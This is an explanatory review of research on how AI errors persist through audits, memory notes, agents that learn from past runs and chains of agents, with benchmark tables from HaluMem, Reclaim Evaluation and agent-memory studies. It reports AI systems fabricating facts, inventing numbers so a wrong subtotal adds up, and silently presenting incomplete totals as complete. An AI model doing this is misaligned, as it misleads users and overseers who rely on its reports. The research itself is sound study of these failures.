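Wu responded by setting aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, with no coding allowed. These sessions kept finding more problems than the automated checks did. Wu also set up a daily job in which a model criticises the previous day's messages. The job found real faults, including a fabrication and two of its own bugs. But it also wrongly reported that a message had been cut short, because of the way it sampled text.

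### What the audits and repairs achieved

Midway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents, asking whether the audit in place before each one could have caught it and whether the checks added since would stop the same kind of failure.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Existing audit could have prevented it fully | 0 of 15 |
| Existing audit could have given a partial warning | 2 of 15 |
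| The audit had no check for that kind of problem | 12 of 15 |
| New checks judged to block at least half of that kind of problem | 13 of 15 |

Wu concludes that audits stop old failures from returning but do not predict new ones. The zero is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because any failure the existing audit had prevented would not have been on the list. The 12 cases in which the audit did not cover the problem are more informative, because running the same checks more carefully would not have helped. The figure of 13 is based on the operators' opinions of their own repairs and counts partial protection as success.

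In a more direct test, Wu deliberately introduced 16 faults into the system, ten of them copies of known incidents and six aimed at suspected weak points. The checks eventually caught all 16, but only after Wu had added new checks in response to earlier misses.

Wu also deliberately broke something that a new check should have detected, and the check still passed. The audit program had been looking for the code of 67 checks in the wrong field, finding nothing there and running an empty instruction, so those checks had passed for months without testing anything. Wu now relies on a new check only after seeing it fail in such a trial.

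To counter fabrication, Wu changed what the models read and how the system instructs them. The software removes alerts from the chat history and adds provenance labels to sources. Nine jobs share instructions that forbid invented facts. The stricter levels of these instructions also ban exact phrases from past fabrications and require the model to tag claims that link different fields as having strong evidence or only a weak association.

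After these changes, the patterns Wu had targeted, including long chains of cause and effect and claims that one thing must "therefore" follow from another, fell by 53–92% in the affected job. Claims with evidence tags rose from none to about nine a day. Both measures describe how the model words its claims. A model can avoid "therefore" and still draw the same unsupported conclusion, and it chooses the evidence tags itself. Wu regards the instructions as a last layer of defence, after keeping stray text out of the context.

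## Memory notes that keep a wrong answer and drop the working

Wu's assistant sent its fabrications to a person, who could question them. When software instead saves a false statement to memory, people might not see it until a model relies on it weeks later. Whether a user can correct it then depends on what else the software saved.

### How false entries get into memory

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests memory products at three stages. During extraction, a product selects what to save from a conversation. During updating, it changes an entry when the user's circumstances change. During question answering, it retrieves entries and a model answers from them. A test of final answers alone can't show whether a mistake came from a false entry, an outdated one or the answering model.

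The benchmark uses 20 fictional users, each with a life story and a long series of conversations with an AI assistant, all generated with the help of language models. The standard version contains 30,073 rounds of dialogue, 14,948 labelled pieces of information and 3,467 questions. Human annotators reviewed 700 sessions and judged about 96% of the labels and questions correct. A longer version adds unrelated conversation until each user's history reaches about a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process).

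The dialogue also includes 2,648 distractors, which are false statements about the user that the assistant makes and the user doesn't confirm. A product that saves one turns a model's false output into a memory entry. In a similar example, the assistant wrongly recalls that a friend called Mark supported the user. The user names Joseph in reply, but the product saves Mark.

The table gives percentages for the standard version. GPT-4o wrote the answers and scored all three stages. Answers that were neither correct nor false were omissions, where the model lacked the entry it needed.

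| Product | Information saved | Distractors ignored | Updates made correctly | Correct answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 15.2 |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 54.1 | 22.2 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 53.0 | 19.2 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 35.3 | 30.0 |

MemOS saved the largest share of what it should have, but it also stored more than half of the distractors. Memobase ignored four in five distractors, apparently because it saved so little overall. Wrong updates were rare, at just over 1% at most, but the products missed between 37% and 94% of the updates they should have made. Often they had never saved the original fact, so there was nothing to update. When they had saved it, a missed update left an entry that was no longer true.

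Chen and colleagues conclude that errors build up during extraction and updating and then spread to the answers. Their evidence is that the products that did best at the early stages tended to give the best answers, and that answers got worse when extraction did. On the longer version, Mem0 saved only 3% of the information, down from 43%, and its correct answers fell from 53% to 28%. But the additional failures were omissions, and false answers fell slightly, from 19% to 17%. So the results show more clearly that omissions build up than that false information does. Several authors work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS, the product that scored best.

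Later results complicate the idea that better entries lead to better answers. In *MemReader*, also from MemTensor, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide what to save, hold back or ignore. It saved 96.6% of the information and made 94.6% of the updates correctly, yet only 57.0% of answers were correct and 28.7% were false. It ignored just 19.2% of the distractors, so stored falsehoods may explain some of the false answers. The comparison with MemOS isn't quite fair, because Kang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write and score the answers, while their figures for older products match those from GPT-4o.

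Checking notes as they are saved has only partly helped. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) describes a system that verifies each change to memory but still missed 48.6% of updates. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, compare each new entry with related old ones before saving it. They report 73.1% correct answers and 10.2% false ones, the best of these results, but their system used a newer base model than the products they compared it with.

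### The notebooks and the pens

HaluMem measures whether memory entries are right, while *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, June 2026) studies whether a user can still get a wrong entry corrected. Kwon is an independent researcher who worked alone, so others need to repeat the results. That should be fairly easy, because the code is public and a program scores each answer by exact match.

One problem is a shopping bill for 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The notebooks cost $28 and the pens $18, so the total is $46. But the opening message wrongly gives the cost of the pens as $27, so the model gets a total of $55. Later messages build on the wrong figure without recalculating it. The software then saves one short note and ends the session. In a new session, a model reads only that note and a request for a correction.

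| Message in the new session | If the note contains only "$55" | If the note contains the items and prices |
|---|---|---|
| The pens subtotal is wrong | The model has nothing to recalculate | 9 × 2 = 18, and 28 + 18 = 46 |
| Are you sure? | The model can only repeat $55 or decline to answer | The model recalculates and gets $46 |
| The total is definitely $55 | The model can't check the claim | The model gets $46 and can reject the claim |
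| The correct total is $46 | The model can copy $46 but can't check it | The model can confirm it |

A slightly fuller note doesn't help if it leaves out the details needed to correct the error. Suppose it gives both the $55 total and the claim that the pens cost $27. Subtracting gives $28 for the notebooks, but the note lacks the quantity and price needed to work out that the pens really cost $18.

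Kwon calls a note that keeps the conclusion and drops the items "lossy", and one that does the reverse "source-first". The Reclaim Rate measures how often a correction leads to the right answer:

RR(π, g) = Pr[M(m, δ) = y* | drift]

Here M is the model, m is the saved note, δ is the correction, y* is the right answer, and π is the policy for writing the note. The value g, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original material survives. "Drift" means the model accepted the wrong answer in the first session. The correction names the faulty part, such as the pens subtotal, without giving the answer.

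At the harshest setting, g = 0.1, the lossy note contains only the wrong conclusion. With these notes, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recovered the right total in none of 96 trials on 32 arithmetic problems. With source-first notes, it recovered the right total 99% of the time. Grok 4.3, a much stronger model, scored 0% with lossy notes and 100% with source-first notes in 24 trials. Both models still scored 0% when the lossy notes were padded with neutral text to at least the length of the source-first ones, so note length doesn't explain the difference.

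The zero follows almost directly from the setup, as Kwon acknowledges, since no model can recalculate a bill without the numbers. The results for logic puzzles were less absolute because a lossy note still contained a garbled clue. Grok recovered half of those answers and Llama recovered 5%.

Having the numbers doesn't guarantee a correction either. When Llama still had the whole first session in its context, naming the faulty part got it to correct its answer 79% of the time after one turn and 50% after eight. A vague message that something was wrong worked 42% of the time at first and 4% after eight turns. The information was still available, but the model became more likely to keep its answer as the conversation went on, much as in the long conversations that Laban and colleagues studied.

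### When a wrong note is worse than an empty one

The more surprising results come from models that can't recover the answer. Kwon gave eight models the same correction with either a lossy note or an empty one. A model that abstains, or declines to answer, does no harm here. The first two columns of figures show how often each model gave a wrong total when it was free to abstain. The last column shows how often it repeated the planted total from a lossy note when the software required a number.

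| Model | Wrong, lossy note | Wrong, empty note | Repeated the planted total when required to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 54% | not tested |
| DeepSeek Chat | 86% | 3% | not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 85% |

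With the lossy note, half of the models gave wrong answers in many cases where they had otherwise abstained. The other half, from OpenAI and Anthropic, abstained with either note. Size doesn't explain the split, since GPT-4o mini is a small model and was among those that abstained. Its wrong-answer rate of zero may not be stable, though, because Kwon also mentions a run in which the rate was 29%.

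Grok always repeated the planted total, but more than half of the wrong answers from DeepSeek and Qwen differed from it. For those two models, the note seems to have encouraged guessing in general as well as repetition.

Many applications ask a model to fill in a form that another program reads. When the form allowed "INSUFFICIENT" as an answer, the OpenAI and Anthropic models still abstained, and Grok began to abstain. When the field required a number, every model tested often entered the planted total. When the note was empty, models often entered a wrong number in the same required field, but never the planted one. Sonnet refused to fill the field in half of the empty-note trials, but it entered the planted total every time the note contained it.

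Warnings can also fail to reach the next program. In a test based on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about bookings, some notes contained a false departure or booking time. Opus put a wrong time on its answer line in 49% of trials, and in none when the note was empty. It marked the time as unverified in every case, but software that reads only the time would miss that warning.

The same choice arises when a model acts. Kwon adapted 12 shopping cases from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, and required models to act on a lossy note. When they could transfer the customer to a person, GPT-5.4 and Opus always did so, while Llama 3.3 70B made the wrong exchange 96% of the time. Without that option, GPT-5.4 made the wrong exchange in 79% of trials, Grok in 92%, and Opus, which usually refused to act, in only 4%. Twelve cases are too few for precise rates, but the difference is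 large enough to support giving agents a way to stop or ask for help.

A model working from a lossy note may not use the right answer even when the user supplies it. Llama and Sonnet accepted the correct total whenever the user gave it. Opus's caution prevented false answers, but it also meant that Opus used the correct total in only 22% of trials. It abstained in the rest, presumably because it had no way to check the figure.

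### One error across eight purchases

Kwon also tested chains of sessions, passing each session's note to the next. At every step, the model was given one new purchase and stated the running total. The software compressed the exchange into a note of at most 200 characters, and the next session received only that note. In each chain, Kwon added $7 to the stated cost of the first purchase. After the last step, Kwon sent a single correction asking for the true total.

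The table shows the average number of wrong totals with lossy notes, then how often the final correction worked with each kind of note.

| Purchases | Llama: wrong totals | Llama: corrected, lossy | Llama: corrected, source-first | Sonnet: wrong totals | Sonnet: corrected, lossy | Sonnet: corrected, source-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 12% | 100% | 0.8 | 19% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 17% | 88% | 1.4 | 12% | 100% |
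| 4 | 3.0 | 8% | 75% | 3.0 | 0% | 69% |
| 8 | 7.3 | 0% | 0% | 7.0 | 0% | 0% |

Much of the increase in wrong totals occurs because longer chains have more steps. On average, Llama was wrong on 0.7 of 1 step (70%) in the shortest chain and 7.3 of 8 (91%) in the longest. The count also treats any correct addition to a wrong starting figure as an error, whereas Sinha and colleagues excluded such cases from theirs. The experiment therefore shows that an old error persists, but not that it makes the model worse at adding. It also shows error reproduction, because sessions that read a wrong total wrote new wrong totals into later notes.

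To test whether repeated saving and reading caused the errors, Kwon ran the same chains without the extra $7. Neither model produced a wrong total at any length, so repetition alone was harmless in this task. With the $7 restored and the items kept in the note, the models could usually correct the total in short chains, even though they went through as many sessions as with the lossy notes. Adding filler to the lossy notes did not help Llama correct the total. The chains that recovered differed from those that didn't because their notes kept the items.

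The source-first results also fit this explanation, including the failures. Longer lists of purchases exceeded the 200-character limit, so the software dropped the earliest items. With four purchases, the share of chains in which the correction worked exactly matched the share in which the whole list fitted. With eight, the whole list never fitted and the correction never worked.

The test used only 24 chains for Llama and 16 for Sonnet at each length, and the longest chains had just eight simple additions. The clean result without a planted error might not hold for longer or harder work. Models in the running-sum task eventually made their own mistakes, and a lossy note would preserve those as well as it preserves a planted one.

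### Asking a model to keep the working

In most of these tests, Kwon's program wrote the source-first notes with the relevant facts already identified. A real system has to find those facts in a conversation. To test whether a model could do this, Kwon used a short prompt telling it to keep every quantity, fact and unit needed for the answer, and not to present the answer itself as established.

When Llama wrote the notes, the correction worked in 49% to 88% of trials, depending on the task and on which model read them. When Sonnet both wrote and read the notes, it worked on all 32 arithmetic problems. Across rewordings of the prompt with the same meaning, success ranged from 38% to 78% when Llama, the weaker writer, wrote the notes, but only from 94% to 100% when Opus did. On logic puzzles, the special prompt did no better than an ordinary running summary, which often kept the necessary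 clues.

Using a better model to write the notes helps with some kinds of memory but not others. In a smaller test of 24 trials, Kwon replaced Llama with Sonnet as the writer and kept Llama as the reader. Successful corrections on arithmetic rose from 38% to 88% with the summary feature of LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, but fell from 25% to 12% with Mem0, which extracts separate facts. Mem0's notes contained dozens of numbers that never appeared in the conversation. Some were correct calculations, but others were invented. In one case, the planted subtotal led to a false number of pens that made the subtotal add up.

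Simple retrieval also did badly, even though it stored the original messages. The prices appeared once, while later messages kept repeating the wrong total, so searches tended to return those later messages. Searching for items and quantities instead barely helped.

A more realistic test used sessions of about 25 turns, in which the amount owed depended on a dull detail, such as a rate or an exemption, hidden among distractions. As the space for notes shrank, the success rate of corrections based on Llama's ordinary summaries fell from 46% to 0%, while corrections based on its source-first notes succeeded 56% to 82% of the time. GPT-4o mini read the notes in every trial, and all three subject areas were artificial, so results may differ with other models or subjects.

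If one item doesn't fit in a source-first note, the model may add up the rest and report a total that looks complete. Opus did this without warning in all 96 trials with shortened lists. A user who might have recognised the old wrong total may not recognise this new one. With an added line giving how many of the original items were in the note, Opus mentioned the gap or abstained in 94 of 96 trials, but Llama did so in only 6 of 96.

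Irrelevant items cause trouble even when there are few important ones. Kwon mixed four purchases with products the shopper had considered but not bought. When the program filled the note in order, eight such products were enough to crowd out real purchases and reduce successful corrections to zero. Counting items doesn't help, because a full note can contain the wrong ones.

Keeping the items also gives a weaker model only limited protection against a persistent user. When a user repeated a wrong total over four messages, Llama accepted it every time, although its note contained everything needed to reject it. Sonnet and Opus kept the correct total every time. Leaving out the old conclusion also helps weaker models slightly. Llama recovered 100% of answers when the note contained only the items, and 95% when it also contained the wrong total. If there is room for both, including the conclusion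 doesn't hurt a strong model, which can use it as a cross-check.

### Recalculating before saving

The system can catch a shortened list more reliably before it saves the note, while it still has the full conversation. A program calculates the answer from the whole session and again from the proposed note, and flags the note as incomplete if the answers differ. For the shopping bill, the full list gives $46, but a note containing only "7 notebooks at $4" gives $28.

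This check is ordinary arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on a model following a warning. In Kwon's tests it flagged all 456 shortened notes. Corrections worked for 93% of the notes that passed and for none of those it flagged. The check worked nearly as well when the list included irrelevant products. Of the 177 such notes that passed because they still contained every purchase, only three led to a failed correction.

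Passing the check means only that the note gives the same result as the session. If the session itself wrongly listed the pens at $3, both calculations would use that price and agree. Finding that mistake would take outside evidence, such as a receipt. The check also needs code that selects the right calculation. Kwon's benchmark supplied the correct total, but a working system would have to identify the purchases in a conversation and choose the calculation itself.

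### Which memories this applies to

Most of the tasks have an answer that a program can calculate or look up, but much of what assistants save does not. A note that a user "prefers to work alone" may rest on remarks scattered over months, and no short list of facts would let a model derive it again. The general rules that some agents infer from past tasks have the same problem.

Kwon tried to estimate how common the calculable kind is by having two models classify 300 real conversations and task records. Their classifications differed too much for the totals to be reliable. One model identified a compact, checkable source in 22% of ordinary chats, and the other did in 78%. Both rates were higher in records of agents using tools, at 61% and 99%. The problem is therefore probably more relevant to agents that carry figures, times and order details than to casual conversation.

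Planted errors may also exaggerate how often models repeat a stored mistake. In a small test, Kwon let Llama make its own arithmetic errors and saved the wrong totals without the items. Llama abstained in all ten cases, so it didn't repeat the wrong totals, though it still couldn't recover the right ones.

All of this assumes that the software has discarded the original conversation. If it keeps the conversation and saves a link to the relevant part with each note, a model can look up the prices when someone questions the total. The model can then correct a note that contains only the conclusion, if the software follows the link and finds the right passage.

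## Agents that learn from their own past runs

Some agents save the trajectory of each task, usually with a label for success or failure. When a new task arrives, the software adds the trajectories of the most similar past tasks to the context as examples. The model's weights stay the same, so the agent improves only if it has better examples to imitate. If the examples contain mistakes, it may imitate those too.

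### Imitating the most similar run

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this imitation in three agents. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples and worked through at least 1,200 tasks. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, now an old and fairly weak model.

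Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled the one retrieved from memory, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output, a pattern they call experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't prove imitation, because similar tasks tend to have similar right answers. Their experiments with the contents of memory are better evidence of imitation.

They compared four rules for what to store. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

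| What the system stored | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a model judged good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every run was worse than storing nothing new, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. The strictest filter worked best for all three agents. Xiong and colleagues call this filter human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing outputs with known answers, which agents seldom have in ordinary use. Filtering by a model's judgement, which is more realistic, nearly doubled accuracy on patient records but made the driving agent perform worse than it did with its original examples.

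To measure the harm from stored errors, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving task with the same retrieved examples, but replaced each path the agent had planned with the correct one. From the start, the agent did worse with its original memory than with the corrected examples. The gap widened over more tasks when the system stored every run or let a model judge which runs to keep, as one would expect if poor paths served as examples for further poor paths, which the system then stored. With the strict filter, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its original memory.

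Xiong and colleagues call the whole process error propagation. This process also includes error reproduction in the sense used here, because the agent saves the flawed new path to its memory.

Deleting entries helped when the system could judge results accurately. One method deleted an entry that had been retrieved several times if the tasks using it had gone badly on average. When results were judged against known answers, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on patient records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks, with a smaller gain in driving. Inaccurate judgements lead the system to delete good examples as well as bad ones. When a model judged the results, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, and driving also got worse.

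### From past runs to general rules

Trajectories are long and full of details that matter only once, so many agents store abstractions instead. To infer a rule from a trajectory, a model has to guess which of the many actions led to the result. A success label doesn't identify those actions, because an agent can succeed for reasons unrelated to the rule.

*Hippo* (2026) describes a case of this kind on GitLab, a code-hosting website. One task asked which projects with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to, and the expected answer was "N/A". The model that wrote a lesson from this task could see the expected answer, and its lesson advised returning "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks that had real answers, but it answered "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each. A later version wrote a lesson about sorting the projects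 by stars and checking the counts, and the agent then succeeded in every attempt. In that version, the developers had both hidden the expected answer and excluded lucky successes, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

A bad rule can also leave traces in the agent's history. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle:

old rule → new trajectory → retrieved trajectories → new rule

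The old rule enters the agent's context and influences its actions. The software saves the resulting trajectory, and a model later reads it to write another rule. That model may never see the old rule, but it may infer the same mistake from the actions that rule encouraged. Wang and colleagues use the term "error reproduction" only for an error that returns in a newly written abstraction.

### A lamp rule that survives deletion

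In one kind of ALFWorld household task, an agent must examine an object by the light of a desk lamp, which it does by holding the object while the lamp is on. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a stored rule that the task is complete once the object is beside the lit lamp. ExpeL, an existing method, had inferred this rule from a run that contradicted it. An agent that followed the rule failed a task it could do without memory.

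The table continues the story with invented events. Run A is the original success, and run B is the agent's later failure with a mug.

| Event | Rules in memory | Runs in memory |
|---|---|---|
| A model misreads run A | "Leave the object beside the lit lamp" | A |
| The agent follows the rule and fails | The same rule | A, B |
| A model guesses that the agent turned the lamp on too late | The same rule, plus "Turn the lamp on before leaving the object beside it" | A, B |
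| The operator deletes the original rule | "Turn the lamp on before leaving the object beside it" | A, B |
| The operator deletes the second rule | None | A, B |
| A model draws a lesson from run B again | A rule about leaving the object beside the lamp may return | A, B |

The second rule corrects something that wasn't the problem and keeps the false assumption about where the object should be. The failure label shows that run B failed, but not which action caused the failure.

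Wang and colleagues express the effect of deletion in set notation. Let S be the stored abstractions, D the stored descendants of the bad one, M the saved trajectories, and R whatever the operator deletes from S. With − for before the deletion and + for after it:

S⁺ = S⁻ \ R

D⁺ = D⁻ \ R

M⁺ = M⁻

If R contains only the original rule, all its descendants remain, and even if R contains every descendant, the trajectories remain. Both results follow from the definition of deletion, but neither implies that the error will return. A model that compared runs A and B might notice that the agent was holding the object in A and write a correct rule.

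In one attempt to write a rule, the chance that a bad rule returns is qαη. Here q is the chance that the retrieved trajectories come from tasks in which a bad rule was in the context, α is the chance that the new rule is also bad when that happens, and η is the chance that the system then saves it. With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the result is 10%. An operator can lower q by leaving affected runs out of the search, α by writing better rules, and η by checking rules before saving them.

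Research on removing users' private data from agents has found that deleting every descendant is difficult. In tests reported in *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting a stored record had no effect on leaks, because its content survived in the agent's answers, summaries, plans and cached text. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a thorough remedy, which is to treat everything a model read while writing a memory as a parent of that memory. Under this rule, when the model reads a whole session and earlier summaries, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erases 74.8% of the derived memories.

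Many of those memories would also rest on sound material. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) therefore separates descendants that depend only on the deleted memory from those with other sources. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) instead proposes repairing descendants in order, because one repaired summary or skill may depend on another. To handle the lamp rule, any of these methods would need a record of which rules were in the agent's context during run B.

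### Guidance that lasts for one task

Wang and colleagues propose Anti-Persistence, a memory design that saves trajectories and outcomes but no rules. For each new task, the system retrieves some trajectories and either shows them to the agent unchanged or has a model write guidance from them. It discards any guidance after the task.

The guidance can be action patterns from successful runs, a broader plan based on successful runs, or warnings based on failed ones. In a constructed example, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the table. Memory contains one run in which the agent tried to heat a tomato without picking it up, and another in which it put a potato on the table before heating it. A model turns these into warnings, the agent uses them to heat the egg, and the software then saves the new run without the warnings.

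A selector chooses among the four options by looking at up to ten similar past tasks. Each option gets the score

U = r̂ + 0.5 √(ln N / n)

Here r̂ is the option's average reward on those tasks, giving more weight to similar and recent ones. N is the number of tasks retrieved, and n is how many of them used that option. A success earns 1 point, a failure earns 0, and an extra model call to write guidance subtracts 0.05. The square-root term favours options with few trials, so the selector doesn't drop an option after one bad result.

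Wang and colleagues tested the design with Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The memory then stayed fixed while the agent attempted 60 to 134 separate test tasks. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

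The table gives success after the tenth round, averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent's memory kept | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Abstractions | 49.0% |
| Trajectories and abstractions | 49.3% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Trajectories, with guidance discarded after use | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence beat stored trajectories and stored abstractions in all nine combinations, and beat the two used together in eight. It needed about as many model calls per task as trajectories alone (about 9.3 compared with 9.5).

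Only Anti-Persistence had a selector, so these averages don't isolate the effect of what the agents stored. In a closer comparison, both versions used newly written guidance and differed only in whether the software kept it for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
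| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Storing the guidance lowered Llama's ALFWorld score by 28 points, to no better than the 29.3% it scored without any memory. Qwen's score fell much less.

### Whether errors really reproduce

Stored rules can lower success even if no error reproduces. A bad rule can do direct harm every time the system retrieves it. Guidance that was right for heating an egg may not suit a task with a mug. Stored rules also take up context space that could hold trajectories. The gap in the last table is consistent with error reproduction, but any of these problems could also cause it.

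Wang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by tracing the ancestry of stored abstractions. They flagged an abstraction if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks that retrieved it than on tasks that didn't. An abstraction's parents were those that had been in the agent's context during any run used to write it. In most of the six settings, abstractions with a flagged parent were flagged more often than those without one. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

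This pattern could arise without any inheritance. If a group of tasks is hard, old and new rules about those tasks will tend to accompany failures, and the audit will flag both. An abstraction needed only three retrievals to qualify for a flag, so one chance failure could determine whether it was flagged. Wang and colleagues don't give the group sizes and haven't checked the totals against the detailed logs. They also didn't establish whether a flagged parent and its descendant contained the same mistake. The result supports only an association, which is how they present it.

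Another of their experiments changed the content of the rules directly. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct and an incorrect version of each skill for AppWorld, which tests everyday tasks in simulated apps. On 30 tasks, Qwen succeeded 23% of the time without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. With the incorrect skills, it completed about one fewer task than it did without skills. The skills stayed fixed, so the test measured only their immediate effect, not new errors in memory.

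In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that old abstractions damage new ones. They had GPT-5.4 update its memory as it received a series of grid puzzles, then tested it with that memory. They compared versions of this setup that used the same material in the same order and differed only in what the model could read or change during an update.

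| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old entries | 43.2% |
| Added new entries while able to read the old ones | 50.0% |
| Added new entries without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw trajectories and wrote no abstractions | 76.6% |

Hiding the old entries raised accuracy by 20 points, which is strong evidence that they were making the new ones worse. But the model read the old entries directly while writing new ones, whereas in the cycle that Wang and colleagues describe, old entries affect new ones through the agent's actions. An accuracy score also can't show whether the model repeated an error or made a different one.

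*Honest Lying* (2026) documents an agent repeating one specific error. The agent writes a reflection after each failed attempt and reads it before the next. In tests on 16 ALFWorld environments where the agent's memory had become stuck, none of the 121 reflections mentioned the object of the task, and the agent never succeeded. When a program extracted feedback from the environment instead, 86% of the reflections named the right object.

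Even then, the agent solved only three of the 16 environments, compared with two when it had no memory. A different model, GPT-4o-mini, always named the right object but also solved only two. The repeated error may therefore be due as much to the original model's weakness as to the loop, and correcting it rarely made the task solvable.

### When it pays to keep a rule

Stored abstractions were still better than no memory in all nine of Wang and colleagues' combinations. They also beat stored trajectories in two, both on ALFWorld, but by at most about one point. On ScienceWorld, Gemma did best with both abstractions and trajectories, scoring 56.3% compared with 54.1% for Anti-Persistence, but the Anti-Persistence results varied by about six points between seeds.

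Some models gained more from abstractions in other tests. On AppWorld, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that one method of writing lessons brought Claude Haiku 4.5 to 74%, while the best trajectory-based version reached 70%. When Claude Sonnet 5 managed its own memory, its accuracy on grid puzzles rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48% by step 400. DeepSeek V4 Pro ended at 18%, ten points lower than without memory.

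Repeatedly updating a memory seems to do more damage than abstraction itself. On 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve, its accuracy stayed at 100% with a memory written from all the solutions in one pass. When the memory was updated after each puzzle instead, accuracy fell to 53% by the tenth round, even though the model received correct solutions every time.

One compromise is to check rules before saving them. When GPT-5.5 reviewed each new WebShop skill, the success rate of Wang and colleagues' abstraction memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved skills to Anti-Persistence as a permanent store reduced its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Wang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs for this test, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, but the result suggests that a model's approval doesn't make a skill useful in every system.

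Requiring evidence from later tasks is stricter. *EvoBelief* (2026) relies on a rule only after independent evidence from at least two tasks supports it. On ALFWorld, rules that passed saved the agent from rediscovering the same task requirements and helped it solve more tasks. The lamp rule would probably have failed such a test on its first use. *RPMS* (2026) reports that, also on ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 13 to 14 points higher with rules and past episodes than with the episodes alone.

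An agent can also keep each rule linked to its evidence. Lee and colleagues built a memory in which every rule links to a summary of the run it came from and to the full trajectory. The agent can open these when a rule lacks detail, conflicts with another rule or comes from a failed run. Across eight sets of tasks, this agent averaged 90.2 points, compared with 87.0 for an agent given the same rules without the links and 79.5 for one without memory. For the lamp rule, the links would lead to run A, in which the agent was holding the object.

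The links also reduced new failures. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 4.5% of the time with linked rules and 6.5% with rules alone. Rerunning it without memory produced failures on 9.7% of these tasks, so a failure after adding memory is often unrelated to the memory. A model that reviewed 355 such failures across five memory methods traced 52% to an entry the agent had followed, and judged the entry wrong in 20%. In the remaining cases, the agent misused a valid rule, applied it to the wrong task or chose it over a better one.

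Lee and colleagues wrote their rules once, from runs made without memory, and never updated them. No rule could influence the runs that another rule was based on, so the cycle that Wang and colleagues describe could not begin. If the agent had kept adding rules from its later runs, some links would have led to trajectories that earlier rules had influenced.

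## False answers that return through other agents and the web

A false statement can also return through another agent or a web page. OWASP's threat guide predicts that false information will compound as agents exchange messages. In a test of that prediction with 500 chains of agents, the errors shrank on average.

### Two or three models in a row

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 two-agent chains and 250 three-agent chains on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a prompt. The second received the prompt and the first answer, then wrote an updated answer. In the longer chains, a third agent received the prompt and both earlier answers.

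To score an answer, a model and a set of rules split it into claims small enough to check one at a time. "Vaccines train the immune system, and Edward Jenner tested one in 1796" contains two claims. The first part of the score, R, measures how far each claim is in meaning from the closest item in a list of verified facts, and adds a penalty if the claim resembles a known kind of hallucination. The second part, J, comes from a language model that judges whether each claim is correct, unsupported, fabricated, contradictory or inconsistent with its context. Both are averages over all the claims in the answer, and the final score combines them:

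h = wR + (1 − w)J

The weight w is higher when the verified facts match the claims well. A score of 0 is best and 1 is worst. A single claim can score anywhere in between, so h = 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of the claims are false.

Two further measures track the change along a chain. The step-wise propagation factor compares an agent's score with that of the agent just before it, and the amplification factor compares the last agent with the first:

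ρᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁) / hᵢ₋₁

A = h_last / h_first

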